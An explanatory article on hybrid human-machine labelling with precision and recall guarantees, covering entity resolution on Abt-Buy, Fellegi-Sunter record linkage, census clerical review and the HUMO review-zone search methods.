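# Human-machine hybrid labelling with precision and recall guarantees: choosing which automated decisions a person must check

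## Precision, recall and the cost of checking a classifier's labels

In human-machine hybrid labelling, a classifier labels most of a large collection of items and people label the rest. People make fewer mistakes than the classifier, but they are slower and cost far more. The same trade-off comes up when a company merges two customer databases, lawyers search a few million documents for the relevant ones, or a hospital reads screening scans.

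Each item in a fixed pool is truly positive or truly negative. A machine score ranks the items from those that look most negative to those that look most positive. A person, the checker, can inspect some of the items but far from all of them. The finished labelling, which combines human and machine labels, must meet set targets. For example, at least 95 per cent of the items marked positive must really be positive, and the marked items must include at least 95 per cent of all the positives in the pool. The problem is to choose which items the checker inspects and to decide when the checker has inspected enough.

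### Two shops and a network switch

Much of the work on this question comes from entity resolution, the task of deciding which records refer to the same real-world thing. A standard test case is Abt-Buy, the catalogues of two American electronics retailers. Leipzig University's *Benchmark datasets for entity resolution* lists 1,081 records from Abt and 1,092 from Buy, with 1,097 true matches, or pairs of records that refer to the same product.

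RLTK's *Real world example*, a tutorial for a Python record-linkage toolkit, includes a row for Buy's "Linksys EtherFast EZXS88W Ethernet Switch". Abt's matching product page, *Linksys EtherFast 8-Port 10/100 Switch*, has the same model number in its title and adds the number of ports. Buy also sells a "Linksys EtherFast EZXS55W Ethernet Switch". Its name differs from the first by two characters, but it is a different product, which Abt's page *Linksys EtherFast10/100 5-Port Auto-Sensing Switch* lists with five ports instead of eight.

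A simple machine score for a pair is the share of distinct words across the two names that appear in both. Buy's EZXS88W name and Abt's EZXS88W title share four words out of seven, which gives 0.57. Buy's EZXS55W name and the same Abt title share three out of eight, or 0.38. The score puts these two pairs in the right order, but it often gets the order wrong. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis, 2026) points out that a single token (128GB against 256GB) can separate two products whose names otherwise agree, while "PS5" and "PlayStation 5" have no word in common.

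Pairing every Abt record with every Buy record gives about 1.18 million pairs, nearly all of them non-matches, so systems filter the pairs first. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017), who introduced the HUMO system in *Enabling Quality Control for Entity Resolution*, dropped every pair whose weighted similarity fell below 0.05. That left a pool of 313,040 pairs with 1,085 true matches. The filter also removed twelve true matches, which checking pairs in the pool cannot recover. A guarantee of finding 95 per cent of the matches in the pool therefore covers only 94 per cent of the matches between the two shops.

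In *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), Pavani, Aluri and colleagues at Walmart put the price of machine labels at about $450 per million pairs for a large language model and $12 for a small matcher trained on that model's answers. At those rates, labelling the whole Abt-Buy pool would cost about $140 with the language model or about $4 with the matcher. A person who spent half a minute on each pair would need 2,600 hours. Yet *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (2025) notes that full precision in this task would require experts to inspect every pair.

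### Two kinds of error

A finished labelling can go wrong by marking as a match a pair that isn't one (a false positive) or by passing over a pair that is (a false negative). Precision and recall count the two separately:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of items labelled positive that are truly positive. Recall is the share of truly positive items that are labelled positive.

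Karapiperis and colleagues ran several pipelines on Abt-Buy without training any of them for the task. The pipeline with the best overall score used a 12-billion-parameter language model for the final decision and reached precision 0.833 and recall 0.914. One in six of the matches it declared was wrong, and it missed about one true match in twelve. That may be good enough for a price-comparison site, but if the targets are 0.95 for both precision and recall, a person has to find the errors.

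To see how a limited amount of checking helps, suppose 1,000 pairs are sorted by score and divided into five unit subsets (blocks of items with neighbouring scores) of 200 pairs each. The machine rejects the two lowest-scoring subsets and accepts the two highest-scoring ones. A person checks the middle subset, and we assume for now that they make no mistakes.

| Subset, lowest scores first | True matches among 200 pairs | Who decides | Pairs labelled positive | True matches among those |
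|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | machine rejects | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | machine rejects | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | person checks | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 180 | machine accepts | 200 | 180 |
| 5 | 198 | machine accepts | 200 | 198 |
| All | 470 | | 480 | 458 |

Precision is 458/480 = 0.954 and recall is 458/470 = 0.974. Without a checker, the machine would have to accept or reject all 200 pairs in the middle subset. If it rejected them, precision would be 0.945 but recall only 0.804. If it accepted them, recall would be 0.974 but precision would drop to 0.763.

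The table shows the three zones used throughout this field: items the machine labels negative (D−), items it labels positive (D+), and, between them, the review zone (D_H), which goes to a person. Suppose the budget allows another 200 checks. Using them on subset 4 would remove twenty false positives and raise precision to 458/460 = 0.996, with recall unchanged. If they went to subset 2 instead, they would recover ten missed matches and raise recall to 468/470 = 0.996, but precision would rise only from 0.954 to 0.955.

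If the checker makes no mistakes, every false positive is among the pairs the machine accepted, and every false negative is among the pairs it rejected. A precision target therefore raises the upper edge of the review zone, and a recall target lowers the bottom edge. In the example, raising both targets to 0.98 requires extending the zone in both directions, which increases the number of checks from 200 to 600.

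### Why accuracy is the wrong target

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a poor target when positives are rare. In the Abt-Buy pool, about one pair in 289 is a true match. A program that rejects every pair is right about 311,955 of the 313,040 pairs, so its accuracy is 99.65 per cent, but its recall is zero.

A classifier that finds some true matches can even make more errors than one that finds none. Chen and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, on Abt-Buy and got precision 0.47 and recall 0.35. At those rates over the whole pool, it would find about 380 true matches, miss 705 and declare roughly 430 false ones. That is more than 1,130 errors, compared with 1,085 for the program that finds nothing.

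Precision also has a weakness here, because it depends on how many negatives could be mistaken for positives. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, built a balanced test set of 2,194 Abt-Buy pairs, half of them matches and half random non-matches. A simple word-overlap rule scored precision 0.994 and recall 0.910 on it, with about six false positives among the 1,097 non-matches. The same error rate among the 311,955 non-matches of the filtered pool would give about 1,700 false positives and fewer than 1,000 true positives, for a precision of about 0.37. The real figure would probably be lower, since the filter has already removed the easiest non-matches.

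Combining precision and recall into one score, usually their harmonic mean, F1, doesn't help much. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) describes a benchmark for linking companies to their parents. Answering "yes" to every pair earns an F1 of 98.6 out of 100 on one part of the test data and 18.5 on another. The difference comes entirely from the share of positives, which is 97.3 per cent in the first part and 10.2 per cent in the second. Separate targets for precision and recall at least show which kind of error a labelling suffers from.

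### What a sample can promise

All of these figures come from test sets with known correct labels. A new pool has no such labels, so the classifier's precision and recall on it are unknown until someone checks some of the items. The standard remedy is to check a random sample and use it to estimate both for the whole pool.

The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. Shrestha revised the instructions for a language model and tested the new version on 67 pairs that the model had got wrong, plus 50 controls. It fixed 28 of the 67 and broke one control, but across all 2,194 pairs, recall fell from 0.902 to 0.846. Errors made up more than half of the small sample, so the test included many labels to fix and relatively few that the new version could break. If it broke one in fifty of the 2,086 pairs that the model had originally got right, it would add about 40 errors,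 enough to cancel most or all of the gain.

Suppose instead that the checker draws 59 pairs at random from a large D+ zone and finds that all 59 are true matches. If only 95 per cent of the zone's pairs were true matches, the probability of this result would be 0.95^59, or 4.8 per cent, and it would be lower still for a worse zone. The checker can therefore state, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 95 per cent of the zone's pairs are true matches. This figure is a one-sided confidence bound, computed from the sample by a method that overstates the true precision in at most 5 per cent of samples. It is one-sided because it limits only how low the precision could be. If the sample contains one error, the checker needs to have checked 93 pairs in total to state the same bound.

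Guaranteeing recall requires an upper bound on the number of matches hidden in D−, and when positives are rare, a tight bound takes a great many checks. Suppose the machine rejects 300,000 of the Abt-Buy pairs and a random thousand of them contain no match. The upper bound on the share of matches is then 0.3 per cent, which allows for about 900 missed matches out of the 1,085 in the pool. To lower the limit to 54, or 5 per cent of the total, the checker would have to inspect more than 16,000 rejected pairs without finding a match. Randomly sampling the rejects is impractical at these rates, which is why so many schemes use the machine score and assume that groups of items with lower scores contain a smaller share of matches.

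### Stopping at the first success

A bound that is sound for a single test stops being sound if the checker keeps testing until one passes. Suppose the true precision of a D+ zone is just under the required 0.95, so any pass is a mistake. The checker inspects 59 pairs and stops if there are no errors. Otherwise, the checker continues to 93 pairs in total and stops if there is at most one error. If that test also fails, the checker continues to 124 pairs and allows two errors. Each test alone has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the zone, but because the checker tries again after each failure, the chance of a wrong pass grows from 4.8 per cent after the first test to 7.5 per cent after the second and 9.3 per cent after the third.

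The risk of passing the bad zone grows this slowly only because the tests share most of their data. If each test used a fresh sample and had a 5 per cent risk of passing the zone, the probability of passing it at least once in ten tests would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the tests in advance. If three tests are planned and each is allowed a third of the 5 per cent risk, the first needs 80 clean checks instead of 59. Another is to use wider bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. Both remedies require extra checks, which are tempting to skip because checking until the target is met is a natural way to design a system. *r-HUMO* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a successor to HUMO that works in this way, updating its bounds on precision and recall between rounds of checking and stopping once both meet their targets.

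### The fewest checks that meet both targets

Chen and colleagues wrote the whole task down as an optimisation problem, and Hou and colleagues took it over unchanged. The user supplies a precision target α, a recall target β and a confidence level θ. The system then looks for the labelling that makes

|D_H|, the number of items in the review zone,

as small as possible, subject to

P(precision ≥ α) ≥ θ and P(recall ≥ β) ≥ θ.

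If the checker is reliable, a solution always exists, because sending everything to a person meets any target. Someone who knew the five counts in the example could find the best solution by hand. With both targets at 0.95, and moving whole subsets at a time, checking the middle subset is enough, and no option with fewer checks meets both targets. In practice, the counts that matter most are those in D− and D+, which the checker hasn't looked at, so the system has to estimate them. θ is the allowance for error in those estimates.

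The precision and recall conditions are separate. With θ at 0.9, each target may fail one time in ten, and in the worst case the failures never coincide, so the chance of meeting both targets could be as low as 0.8. The human work to be minimised includes inspecting pairs only to estimate the matches in D− or D+, since each of these takes as much work as a pair in the review zone. A scheme can sample pairs to shrink that zone, or it can skip the sampling, rely on the ordering of the scores and check a wider zone.

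## Record linkage with a clerical review zone

Statistical offices met this problem decades before machine learning was common, because they often hold two files about the same people with no shared identifier. Joining such files is called record linkage, and it is the same task as entity resolution. In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, gave the three-zone idea its classical form in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. Their rule classifies each pair of records as a link, a non-link or a possible link. Links make up D+, non-links make up D−, and possible links make up the review zone. A clerk compares the two records in each possible link by eye, which statisticians call clerical review.

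### Match weights

A computer compares two records field by field and notes which fields agree. Two probabilities describe each field:

- m, the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house, change their names and make typing errors.
- u, the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people.

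The likelihood ratio m/u measures how much more often agreement occurs among true matches than among non-matches. For a field that disagrees, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u). If the fields are independent within each class of pair, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up. The sum is the match weight, which serves as the machine score:

weight = sum of log₂(m/u) over fields that agree + sum of log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) over fields that disagree

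Suppose the files contain only a name, with m = 0.95 and u = 0.01, and a birth year, with m = 0.90 and u = 0.02. Agreement on the name adds 6.6 to the weight, and disagreement subtracts 4.3. Agreement on the birth year adds 5.5, and disagreement subtracts 3.3. With thresholds at 8 and −2, the four possible agreement patterns are classified as follows.

| Name | Birth year | Weight | Share of true matches | Share of non-matches | Outcome |
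|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 12.1 | 85.5% | 0.02% | link |
| agrees | differs | 3.3 | 9.5% | 0.98% | clerk |
| differs | agrees | 1.2 | 4.5% | 1.98% | clerk |
| differs | differs | −7.6 | 0.5% | 97.02% | non-link |

Real systems use more fields and finer comparisons. Fellegi and Sunter gave agreement on a rare surname more weight than agreement on a common one, because two strangers are less likely to share a rare surname. They gave a missing field a weight of zero.

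### The smallest review zone for given error rates

The rule can make two kinds of error without a clerk seeing the pair. It can link a non-match, with probability μ, or reject a true match, with probability λ. In the example, μ is 0.0002, the non-match share in the top row, and λ is 0.005, the true-match share in the bottom row.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that, among all rules that use the same field comparisons and keep to fixed error rates μ and λ, the one that sends the smallest share of pairs to clerical review sorts the patterns by likelihood ratio. It links pairs from the top of this ordering until it has used up μ, and rejects pairs from the bottom until it has used up λ. If an allowance runs out partway through a pattern, a random selection of the pairs with that pattern goes to the clerk.

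To see why, recall that μ limits the share of non-matches that can be linked automatically. Linking the pairs that agree only on name would link 0.98 per cent of non-matches and spare the clerk from reviewing 9.5 per cent of true matches. Linking the pairs that agree only on birth year would link twice as many non-matches and less than half as many true matches. Every rule that reaches the limit links the same share of non-matches, so the best rule is the one that links the most true matches. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the list, with matches and non-matches swapped.

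The proof shows that the rule minimises clerical review among true matches and among non-matches separately, so the rule is optimal however rare true matches are. Any pair of thresholds is optimal for some pair of error rates, so an office that moves a threshold still has an optimal rule, but for different values of μ and λ. The review zone disappears if the office tolerates enough error. Fellegi and Sunter thought the whole linkage was "of doubtful utility" if the zone was large, because manual work was so expensive.

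### Fixed error rates, falling precision

The theorem fixes an error rate for each class of pair, which is not the same as fixing precision and recall on a pool. With a clerk who makes no mistakes, recall averages 1 − λ. Precision, as the Abt-Buy figures showed, also depends on π, the share of true matches in the pool:

precision ≈ π(1 − λ) / (π(1 − λ) + (1 − π)μ)

Two files of 1,000 people each, with 800 people in both, give a million pairs, of which 999,200 are non-matches. The example rule links 684 true matches and about 200 non-matches, and sends the clerk 29,700 pairs, 112 of them true matches. The final labelling includes 796 of the 800 matches, a recall of 0.995, but its precision is only 0.80.

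If both files were ten times as long, with 8,000 people in common, true matches would grow tenfold and non-matches a hundredfold. μ, λ and recall would not change, but false links would rise to about 20,000 and precision would fall to 0.28. Even with the original files, a precision of 0.95 would require a μ of about 0.00004, a fifth of its present value. To reach that, the clerk would have to review about four-fifths of the pairs that agree on both fields, or the office would have to find a third field to compare.

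Some of those false links would be detectable because they would tie one person to two different records. The theorem does not account for these contradictions because it treats each pair separately. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010) notes that practical systems need an additional step to remove them. The paper also defines the "false match rate" as false matches divided by declared matches, which is one minus precision. Most users care about this quantity, which is easy to confuse with μ.

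### When the probabilities are estimates

The theorem also assumes that m and u are known. Fellegi and Sunter offered two ways to estimate them. An office can calculate them from the frequencies of names and known rates of recording error, or it can count how often different combinations of fields agree in the two files and solve for the unknown probabilities. The second method relies heavily on the fields being independent.

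Fields are often not independent. Resnick (2017) points out that two different people who share a first name are more likely to share a last name too, because the distribution of names varies by ethnicity. Names also go in and out of fashion, so they are correlated with birth year. Suppose that two different people with the same name have a 5 per cent chance of sharing a birth year, instead of the 2 per cent assumed above. The top row of the table would then include 0.05 per cent of non-matches. In the million-pair pool, false links would rise from 200 to 500 and precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.61. The weights would stay the same, so they would not reveal the error.

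Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be fairly robust to such dependence if the records held enough identifying information. The ranking may be robust, but the error rates attached to it may not be. Belin's *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques* compared the false-match rate that users of a US Census Bureau program had requested with the actual rate in a 1986 test census of Los Angeles.

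| Rate requested | Share of declared matches that were false |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0627 |
| 0.01 | 0.0602 |
| 0.001 | 0.0497 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0365 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0067 |

Belin attributed the gap to the independence assumption. Part of it may have a simpler cause, because the program seems to have defined the requested rate as a share of non-matches, like μ, while the observed rate is a share of declared matches. In the million-pair example, these two rates are 0.0002 and 0.23, even though the fields are independent. The difference in definitions does not as easily explain why cutting the requested rate fifty-fold, from 0.05 to 0.001, lowered the observed rate by only a fifth.

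In the same data, a loose cutoff produced 15,816 matches, of which 980 were false, and a strict one produced 14,175, of which 95 were false. A clerk would have been useful for the 1,641 pairs between the two cutoffs, because more than half of them were false matches.

Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, proposed to estimate the false-match rate at every possible cutoff from the weights themselves. Their method starts with an earlier linkage in which clerks have already sorted the true matches from the false ones. It uses those labels to find a transformation that gives the weights in each group a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. In a new linkage nobody knows which matches are false, but the weights should still be a mixture of two such curves. An algorithm fits the curves and estimates p, the share of candidate matches that are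 false. The estimated rate at cutoff c is then

false-match rate = p·F(c) / (p·F(c) + (1 − p)·T(c)),

where F(c) and T(c) are the parts of the false-match and true-match curves that lie above c.

Belin's early trials had mixed results. With Los Angeles as the earlier linkage and St Louis as the new one, the method predicted a false-match rate of 1.96 per cent at a cutoff where the true rate was 1.91 per cent. With the cities swapped, it predicted 3.3 per cent where the true rate was 0.8 per cent. Overestimating the rate is safe, but the method sometimes underestimates it.

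Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, tested the method on a far larger scale at the US Census Bureau. They took records already identified by Social Security number, removed the number, and linked the records again by name, date of birth and address. For the main search on Medicare data, the model estimated a false-match rate of 2.2 per cent, but the observed rate was 0.004 per cent. For a search of commercial data by date of birth, the estimate was 1.7 per cent and the observed rate was 6.6 per cent. The weights were concentrated around a few values, and no transformation could make their distribution approximately normal. Layne and colleagues concluded that the method did not suit their data.

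In *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, Winkler offered a way to estimate these rates without labelled examples when true matches stand well apart from other pairs. He thought that doing so in general was probably impossible. If so, a person has to check a sample of pairs when the matches are not so well separated.

### Clerks who decide and clerks who measure

The 2021 census of England and Wales shows how much checking a demanding target can require. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran a separate survey after the census and linked the two to estimate how many people the census had missed. Failing to link a person's two records would have made it look as if the census had missed them, so the ONS set targets of 99.90 per cent for precision and 99.75 per cent for recall. On data from the previous census, its automatic methods reached a recall of about 90 per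 cent. Loosening the threshold found more matches but reduced precision below the target.

*Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy* (Shipsey and Edwards, 2021) sets out a plan for clerks to classify pairs sampled from across the range of match weights. The office would use their answers, rather than the model's own error rates, to set the two thresholds. In the 2011 data, the review zone ran from a match weight of 15.5 to 27.

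The office was more cautious than the 1969 rule. *Linkage methods for Census 2021 in England and Wales* (ONS, 2022) reports that even the highest-scoring pairs included a few wrong ones. The office therefore accepted a high-scoring pair without review only if a separate set of exact rules had also linked it. Fifty clerks handled the rest. Each of these pairs went through the clerical system twice, and a third opinion settled any disagreement.

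Clerks then measured the result:

| Links between people | Number | Checked | False links found | Estimated false links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 425,859 | 20,000 | 1 | 21 |
| Clerical | 22,527 | 2,000 | 13 | 146 |

Overall precision was 99.96 per cent. The clerks made 5 per cent of the links but nearly nine-tenths of the false ones, presumably because they had the hardest pairs. The theorem doesn't limit the clerks' errors, since μ and λ cover only the pairs that the machine decides.

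Rejected pairs are difficult to sample, so ONS estimated recall by sampling people instead. The survey had 12,221 people with no link to the census, and clerks searched the whole census for 800 of them. They found 12, which implies about 184 missed matches and a recall of 99.96 per cent. This method works because a person normally has only one census record to find. However, it is slow and counts only the matches that a clerk can find.

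More recent projects have had less clerical time. The UK Statistics Authority's *MARP Update on the Proof-of-concept for the Longitudinal Population Dataset* (2025) describes an ONS prototype for following the population of England and Wales over time. In the design, clerks find additional links and check a sample of the automatic ones, but the project lacked the time and staff to do either for the prototype. The prototype's rules required a matching address, and many addresses were missing, so 4.6 million pairs that agreed exactly on first name, last name and date of birth were left unlinked. The UK Statistics Authority's *Quality of admin data linkage* (2023) warns that clerical methods developed for censuses and surveys are less accurate on administrative records, so clerks may be less help with such files anyway.

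Clerks have little time, so it matters which pairs they see. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, a project involving NHS England, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) treat this choice as a sampling problem. They list four uses of clerical review: deciding pairs near a threshold, making routine quality checks, auditing different groups of people, and producing training data. Their design divides the pairs into ten bands by match probability, then subdivides each band by which fields agree, by gender, and by how many plausible matches a record has. It samples more heavily where the office wants a tighter estimate.

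A test on 50,000 records with known answers produced about 478,000 candidate pairs. Cutting the share that clerks review from 23 per cent to 7 per cent saved some 76,000 checks but roughly doubled the error in the estimated overall match rate. The estimates worsened most in the middle bands, where true matches and non-matches mix. An office would also want to place its thresholds in those bands, so a sample large enough to audit a finished linkage may be too small to design one.

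ONS is now turning this kind of measurement into a standard tool. *QUAIL* (Linaker, Maizey and colleagues, 2026) describes a package that draws the samples, supports the clerks' review and calculates precision and recall with confidence intervals. Such an audit gives pool-specific figures that μ and λ do not. It usually comes after the office has fixed its thresholds, whereas HUMO samples the pool to choose them.

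## HUMO: people check the pairs of middling similarity

HUMO keeps the three zones of clerical review but sets their boundaries from a checker's labels on pairs in the pool itself, so it doesn't need estimates of m and u. *A Human-and-Machine Cooperative Framework for Entity Resolution with Quality Guarantees* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2017), a two-page demonstration paper, presented a prototype. The full account by Chen and colleagues, which appeared later that year and was revised in 2018, describes three ways to find the boundaries. The first uses only the ordering of the scores, the second uses sampling, and the third combines them.

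### Two edges on one ordering

The system sorts the pool by similarity and cuts it into unit subsets of 200 pairs. It then looks for the two similarity values that bound the smallest review zone meeting the targets α and β with confidence θ. Abt-Buy has 1,566 subsets, which allow about 1.2 million review zones. A computer could quickly try them all given the number of matches in every subset, but a person would have to check 200 pairs to get each of those counts.

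HUMO avoids this by assuming monotonicity of precision. If R(I) is the share of true matches among the pairs whose similarity falls in an interval I, the assumption is that R(I) ≤ R(J) whenever every value in I lies below every value in J. Because this applies to groups of pairs, a non-match can still score higher than a match, provided that the higher group as a whole has at least as large a share of matches.

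Small blocks will break this rule by chance, since one block may contain three matches and the next one up only two. Hou and colleagues say that HUMO needs monotonicity only as a statistical trend, and their plots show this trend on both real pools that Chen and colleagues used.

Arasu, Götz and Kaushik make a similar assumption in *On Active Learning of Record Matching Packages*. Their method chooses examples for a person to label while training a classifier, and it assumes that the classifier's precision and recall change monotonically with its parameters. Bellare, Iyengar and colleagues object in *Active Sampling for Entity Matching* that this "does not usually hold in practice". Their objection concerns a search over many similarity measures at once, whereas HUMO makes the more modest assumption of monotonicity along one combined score. If the assumption fails, however, HUMO's guarantee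 can fail too, while the earlier method, according to Bellare and colleagues, still meets its precision target but finds too few matches.

Having people check a review zone can remove errors that even the best cutoff leaves. In the five-subset example from the first section, the best cut between subsets accepts the top two and makes 114 errors. Having a person check the middle subset reduces that to 34. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* studies how many labels it takes to find a good cutoff without a review zone. Finding the best cutoff on a single score requires a number of labels proportional to the size of the pool. Coming within a fixed percentage of the fewest possible errors takes far fewer, because the number grows only with the square of the logarithm of the pool's size.

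### The baseline: bounds from the edges of the zone

The baseline search starts with a small review zone at a middle similarity value and widens it. Once the checker has labelled the zone, monotonicity puts limits on the pairs that nobody has seen. Let R+ be the match share at the zone's top edge and R− the share at its bottom edge. Every subset above the zone should have a match share of at least R+, and every subset below it should have a share of at most R−. If the checker has confirmed M matches inside the zone, then

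precision ≥ (M + R+·|D+|) / (M + |D+|)

recall ≥ (M + R+·|D+|) / (M + R+·|D+| + R−·|D−|)

The search stops when the first bound reaches α and the second reaches β. Solving for the edge shares gives the two stopping inequalities:

R+ ≥ α − (1 − α)·M / |D+|

R− ≤ ((1 − β) / β)·(M + R+·|D+|) / |D−|

By the first inequality, the match share at the top edge can be somewhat below the precision target, because the confirmed matches are all correct and offset some false ones in D+.

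In the five-subset example, the match shares from bottom to top are 0.01, 0.05, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.99. With both targets at 0.95, the baseline works as follows.

| Subsets checked | Share at bottom edge | Share at top edge | Precision at least | Recall at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.733 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.978 |

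After the first subset, the baseline must allow for as few as 40 per cent of the pairs in D+ being matches, and as many as 40 per cent of those in D−. It stops after 600 checks, although 200 would have been enough. The labelling has precision and recall of 0.996, well above the targets. The machine would have labelled 370 of the 400 extra pairs correctly.

Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline meets both the precision and recall targets if monotonicity holds. This guarantee is certain and needs no confidence level because the baseline draws no random sample.

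The assumption is riskier when matches are sparse. Suppose that D− contains 300,000 of the Abt-Buy pairs and the recall target is 0.95. The second inequality then requires a match share of at most about 0.00018 at the bottom edge. One match in a subset of 200 is a share of 0.005, so if the edge is one subset wide, the search can stop only at a subset with no matches. The baseline's estimate of the matches below would then be zero. But if one pair in a thousand were a match, 82 per cent of subsets would contain none, and the 300,000 pairs would contain about 300 matches. Measuring the share over several subsets together would help, but the edge would have to be more than 5,500 pairs wide for the inequality to hold with even one match in it.

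### A misprint in the precision bound

The precision bound above has M, the number of confirmed matches, in its denominator. Before they describe the searches, Chen and colleagues print a general formula with a different denominator:

precision ≥ (fewest matches in D+ + fewest matches in D_H) / (|D+| + |D_H|)

Here |D_H| counts every pair the checker inspected, including those they rejected. Rejected pairs get a negative label, so they should not count towards precision. In the five-subset example with only the middle subset checked, the printed formula gives 458/600 = 0.763 instead of the correct 458/480 = 0.954.

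This is almost certainly a slip in only the general formula. The formulas for the searches count only confirmed matches, and the experiments could not have succeeded otherwise. With both targets at 0.9, the hybrid search has a person inspect about 37,000 Abt-Buy pairs, but the pool has only 1,085 matches. If the denominator included all the inspected pairs, the bound could never exceed 0.03.

Hou and colleagues reprint the formula unchanged. In a system built from the general definition, the formula would lower the bound for each non-match that the checker rejected. It would give a precision of 0.003 if a perfect checker reviewed the whole Abt-Buy pool.

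### Estimating the match share from a few subsets

The baseline requires a lot of human checking because it uses only the pairs at the edges of the zone to estimate what lies beyond them. The sampling search also uses pairs from beyond the edges. In its simplest form, the checker labels a few random pairs from every subset. If a subset has n pairs and a share p of the sampled ones are matches, the subset contains about n·p matches. Adding up these estimates and their variances gives a range for the number of matches in any run of subsets.

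Sampling even ten pairs from each of the 1,566 Abt-Buy subsets would require 15,660 checks. Most samples from the sparse subsets would contain no matches, so the estimated share of matches would be zero, and so would its variance under the usual formula.

A second form of the search labels only some of the subsets and infers the match shares of the others with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process fits a curve through a few known points, here the match share plotted against similarity, and calculates how uncertain the curve is everywhere else. It treats the shares of all the subsets as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A covariance function, K, sets how closely the shares of two subsets vary together. K is large for subsets with nearly equal similarity and usually shrinks as the difference in similarity grows. A labelled subset therefore gives a good indication of its neighbours'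 shares but little information about distant ones.

Suppose that the checker has labelled k subsets. V lists their average similarities and R their observed match shares. For an unlabelled subset with average similarity v*, the estimated share has

mean = K(v*, V) · K(V, V)⁻¹ · R

variance = K(v*, v*) − K(v*, V) · K(V, V)⁻¹ · K(V, v*)

K(V, V) is a k-by-k table of covariances among the labelled subsets, and K(v*, V) is a row of covariances between the new subset and each labelled one. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed shares. The variance is the uncertainty the new subset would have without any labels, minus the reduction from the labelled subsets.

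With only one labelled subset, the formulas can be worked out by hand. Suppose its match share is 0.40 and every share has a standard deviation of 0.3 before any labelling. A close neighbour whose share has a correlation of 0.9 with the labelled one gets an estimate of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A more distant subset, with a correlation of 0.5, gets an estimate of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The estimate falls towards zero because the version that Hou and colleagues print starts with an assumed share of zero for every subset. Several labelled subsets on either side would keep the estimate from falling in this way.

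The variance depends only on K and on where the labelled subsets lie, not on the observed shares. A pool with a ragged curve therefore gets the same margins of error as a pool with a smooth one, unless the choice of K accounts for the raggedness.

### From estimated shares to two boundaries

To bound recall and precision, the search needs the number of matches in a whole zone. If subset i has nᵢ pairs and an estimated share with mean R̄ᵢ, the total number of matches has

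mean = sum over i of nᵢ·R̄ᵢ

variance = sum over i and j of nᵢ·nⱼ·cov(i, j)

where cov(i, j) is the covariance between the errors in the two estimates. Leaving out the covariances would make the totals look far more certain than they are. If the curve is too low at one point, it is probably too low at neighbouring points as well, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

In a D− zone of 1,500 Abt-Buy subsets, a standard deviation of only 0.001 in each estimated share would amount to 0.2 matches per subset. The standard deviation of the total would be about 8 matches if the errors were independent and 300 if they were perfectly correlated. A recall target of 0.95 allows 54 missed matches, so only the independent errors would be tolerable.

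When θ is 0.9, Hou and colleagues set the lower and upper bounds 1.645 standard deviations below and above the mean. If the model is right, each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The recall calculation uses a lower bound for one group of pairs and an upper bound for another, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10 per cent.

The search sets the lower boundary first. Recall depends on that boundary alone, so the search can move it up as far as the target allows:

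(fewest matches above the boundary) / (fewest matches above + most matches below) ≥ β

With the lower boundary fixed, the search brings the upper one down as far as the precision target allows:

(fewest matches in D_H + fewest matches in D+) / (fewest matches in D_H + |D+|) ≥ α

If the estimates were exact in the five-subset example, the two boundaries would settle on either side of the middle subset. The checker would inspect the 200 pairs in this review zone, compared with 600 under the baseline. The checker must also label the subsets used to fit the curve, and this work can be wasted where the machine's labels were already good.

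### Taking the better of two bounds

The hybrid search calculates both kinds of bound each time it moves an edge of the review zone, and uses whichever gives the smaller zone. Suppose, for example, that D+ consists of ten subsets, or 2,000 pairs, and that the match share at the top edge of the review zone is 0.95. By monotonicity, D+ contains at least 1,900 matches. If the Gaussian process estimates 1,940 matches with a standard deviation of 40, its lower bound is 1,874, so the hybrid uses the edge share. In a large D− zone with few matches, the edge share may give an upper bound of hundreds of missed matches when the Gaussian process gives only a few dozen, so the hybrid uses the Gaussian process.

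This is safe if monotonicity is certain to hold, because the edge shares then never give a false bound. If monotonicity is only a trend, either bound may be wrong, and the hybrid tends to use the one that is too optimistic because it chooses the more favourable of the two.

### Results on publications and products

Chen and colleagues tested the searches on Abt-Buy and on DBLP-Scholar, which links publication records in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, to records in Google Scholar. DBLP-Scholar has 2,616 records on one side and 64,263 on the other, or about 168 million possible pairs. Dropping all pairs with a similarity below 0.2 left 100,077, of which 5,267 were matches. That is one match in 19 pairs, compared with one in 289 on Abt-Buy.

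The machine score was a weighted average of simple text comparisons. For publications, it compared the words in the titles and author lists and the spelling of the venue names. For products, it compared the words in the names and descriptions. Fields with more distinct values got more weight, for much the same reason that Fellegi and Sunter gave more weight to rare surnames. The checker was a program that looked up the correct label, so it made no mistakes.

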